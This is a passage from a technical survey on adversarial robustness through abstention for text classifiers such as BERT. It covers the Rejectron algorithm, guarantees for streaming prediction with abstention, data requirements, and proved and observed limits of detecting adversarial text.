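The theorem assumes that some classifier in the class is correct on every input, natural or not, and that, for any set of examples, the learner can find the classifier in the class that makes the fewest errors on it. It does not limit how many inputs from $Q$ the learner refuses, since refusing all of them may be right if none resemble the training data. A companion theorem covers an attacker who sees the training data and the trained classifier before replacing any of the test inputs.

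The algorithm, called Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$ on the labelled examples. It then searches the class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It stops when no such classifier exists, which takes at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds.

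For instance, suppose each input is a number and each classifier labels one interval positive. The positive training examples run from 2 to 5, and the negative ones are below 1 or above 7. The training data do not determine the labels between 5 and 7. When $\epsilon$ is 5% and a tenth of the test inputs fall in that gap, the algorithm abstains on them. If only a few do, it may still label them, because they cannot add many errors.

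The proof starts from the fact that the correct rule is in the class and agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ still mislabelled more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test inputs, the correct rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new natural inputs, provided there are enough training examples relative to the VC dimension.

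Rejectron assumes that training leaves the classifier unconstrained on some inputs, and it refuses to classify the inputs where this matters. It uses neither a density nor a fitted manifold, so it would still work under its own assumptions if the off-manifold conjecture were wrong about where adversarial texts lie.

Access to unlabelled test inputs is essential, because without it an attacker can find one error and repeat it. Goldwasser and colleagues demonstrated this with images of eight handwritten letters. The attacker found one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 barely changed copies of it to the test set. SelectiveNet, a network that learns from natural data when to abstain, abstained on 24% of this set, only slightly more than the 21% for ordinary letters. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the adversarial set. The second figure presumably counts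 only the copies, since ordinary letters made up half of the set. A simple variant of Goldwasser and colleagues' method, which trained a second model to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and abstentions low at a suitable threshold.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare attacks. Suppose $\epsilon^*$ is 5% and 100 of 10,000 incoming reviews are attacks. The learner could accept and mislabel all 100 and still meet its limit of 10%. The theorem is more useful to a platform facing a lot of similar spam than to one facing a single carefully altered review.

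It also needs a lot of data. A linear classifier on BERT's 768 numbers has a VC dimension of 769. For $\epsilon^* = 5\%$, the formula requires about 45 million labelled texts and as many unlabelled ones. With the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, $\epsilon^*$ exceeds 100%, so the theorem guarantees nothing. If ten fixed directions were enough, as the results of Zheng and colleagues might suggest, $\epsilon^*$ would be about 20%. Some of this data requirement is unavoidable. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes every method needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ examples, compared with about $d/\epsilon$ for ordinary learning without an attacker.

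Requiring a perfect classifier is also unrealistic for reviews. If the best classifier in the class has an error rate of $\eta$ on both natural and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error and refusal rates both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$. An $\eta$ of 8% gives a limit of 10%. BERT's error rate is about 8% on natural IMDB reviews but far higher under attack.

### Abstaining in a stream

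Many systems have to decide about each text as it arrives. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, studied a stream of $T$ inputs in which an attacker may insert any number of inputs. After each decision, the learner sees the correct label but is never told whether the attacker inserted the input. The total error counts every wrong label and every abstention on a natural input, but not abstentions on inserted inputs.

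If the learner knows the natural distribution, the total error grows only as $d^2 \log T$. To see why in a simple case, suppose natural inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above an unknown threshold. The labels seen so far confine the threshold to some interval. When a new input falls inside this interval, the learner gives the label that, if correct, would leave the longer piece of the interval undecided. If the label is wrong, the undecided interval shrinks by at least half. After 14 mistakes it is shorter than 1/10,000, and from then on the learner abstains inside it. In a stream of 10,000 inputs, it would refuse fewer than one natural input this way on average. If the learner could not abstain, an attacker could keep choosing inputs inside the interval and cause mistakes indefinitely.

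For richer classes, Goel and colleagues replace the length of the interval with the probability that $k$ random natural inputs could still receive every combination of labels. The learner must calculate this probability from the natural distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) points out that estimating it directly would take $T^{O(d)}$ samples. A language model can generate text and assign probabilities to it, but even a perfect one could not produce that many samples when $d$ is large.

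Edelman and Goel also proved that if the learner doesn't know the natural distribution, its total error on some classes with a VC dimension of only 1 must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{T}$. In their proof, a stream of 10,000 inputs consists of 100 blocks of 100. Each block draws on its own set of about 100 possible inputs, only one of which is positive. One block, chosen at random, is natural, and the attacker fills the others with convincing imitations. Each time the learner abstains, there is a 1 in 100 chance that it has refused a natural input, and each time it answers "negative", there is about a 1 in 100 chance that it is wrong. Over the whole stream, either choice leads to 100 errors, up to a constant factor.

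Yu and Blanchard (2026) made the trade-off more precise in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, some attacker can force a learner to make, on average, either $T^\alpha/32$ wrong labels or $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ wrong abstentions over $T$ inputs. In a stream of a million inputs, a learner that averages just under one wrong label may therefore have to refuse about 16,000 natural inputs.

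They also gave an algorithm for every class with a finite VC dimension, provided the attacker fixes its inputs in advance. The algorithm runs a separate learner for each guess about which inputs were natural, so the number of learners grows exponentially. Their guarantee against attackers who react to the learner covers only classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers.

Montasser (2026), in *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention*, later removed the assumption that some classifier in the class is always correct. Labels may be arbitrary, and the guarantee compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best classifier in the class. The method uses brackets, which are pairs of classifiers chosen so that wherever the two agree, a third "enclosed" classifier gives the same label. A bracket predicts the shared label where its two classifiers agree and abstains elsewhere,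 so it makes a mistake only when the enclosed classifier does too. The learner chooses among many brackets at random, giving less weight to those that have made mistakes.

The table shows how the total error grows, ignoring logarithmic factors and, in most rows, factors that depend on the class. For Montasser's result without a perfect classifier, the total includes only the wrong labels beyond the number the best classifier makes.

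| Result | Natural distribution | Attacker | Classifiers | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | Known | Reacts to the learner | Any with VC dimension $d$ | $d^2$ |
| Goel and colleagues | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | VC dimension 1 | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Edelman and Goel | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | Linear, in the plane | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Yu and Blanchard | Unknown | Fixed in advance | Any with VC dimension $d$ | $d^2\,T^{3/4}$ |
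| Montasser, a perfect classifier exists | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | Linear in any dimension, some networks | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Montasser, arbitrary labels | Unknown | Reacts to the learner | Linear in any dimension, some networks | $T^{2/3}$ |

The networks in Montasser's result have units that output only 0 or 1, unlike those in language models. Even for linear classifiers on BERT's 768 numbers, his bound on wrong abstentions includes a term of $d^2 \log d \log^2 T$, where $d$ here is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants, this term is larger than the number of texts in the stream unless the stream has at least about two billion. For a stream of a million texts, the bound on the number of brackets would be around $10^{7{,}000}$, so nobody could run the algorithm as written.

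### Proved limits and observed failures

A standard classifier cannot reject an input because it has no output for doing so, though an engineer can add one in minutes. The bell-curve example also proves that a confidence threshold will not reject every input far from the training data. But text classifiers vary in whether they are confident about nonsense, so each one has to be tested.

The $\sqrt{T}$ lower bound comes closest to a proof that a learner cannot recognise attacks, but it applies to specially constructed classes, and even there the share of errors shrinks as the stream grows. For a million inputs, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, or 0.1% of the stream. Tramèr's theorem shows only that robust detection would imply robust classification, so it is not an impossibility result either.

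The evidence that a text classifier cannot learn to reject adversarial text comes from experiments, not from these theorems. Detectors have failed when attackers pushed texts further into the wrong cluster, and classifiers with a "none of these" class have missed kinds of nonsense absent from their training data. A better method could overcome both failures without contradicting the theorems.

The positive guarantees are also far from practical for large text models. The smaller version of BERT has about 110 million parameters. If its VC dimension were also about 110 million, the formula of Goldwasser and colleagues would require about 11 trillion labelled texts for an $\epsilon^*$ of 5%. But such bounds are usually far too pessimistic for neural networks. BERT labels 92% of new reviews correctly after training on 25,000, far fewer than the same reasoning would require. Abstention might likewise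 work much better in practice than the theorems guarantee, but only experiments with adaptive attacks could show that.
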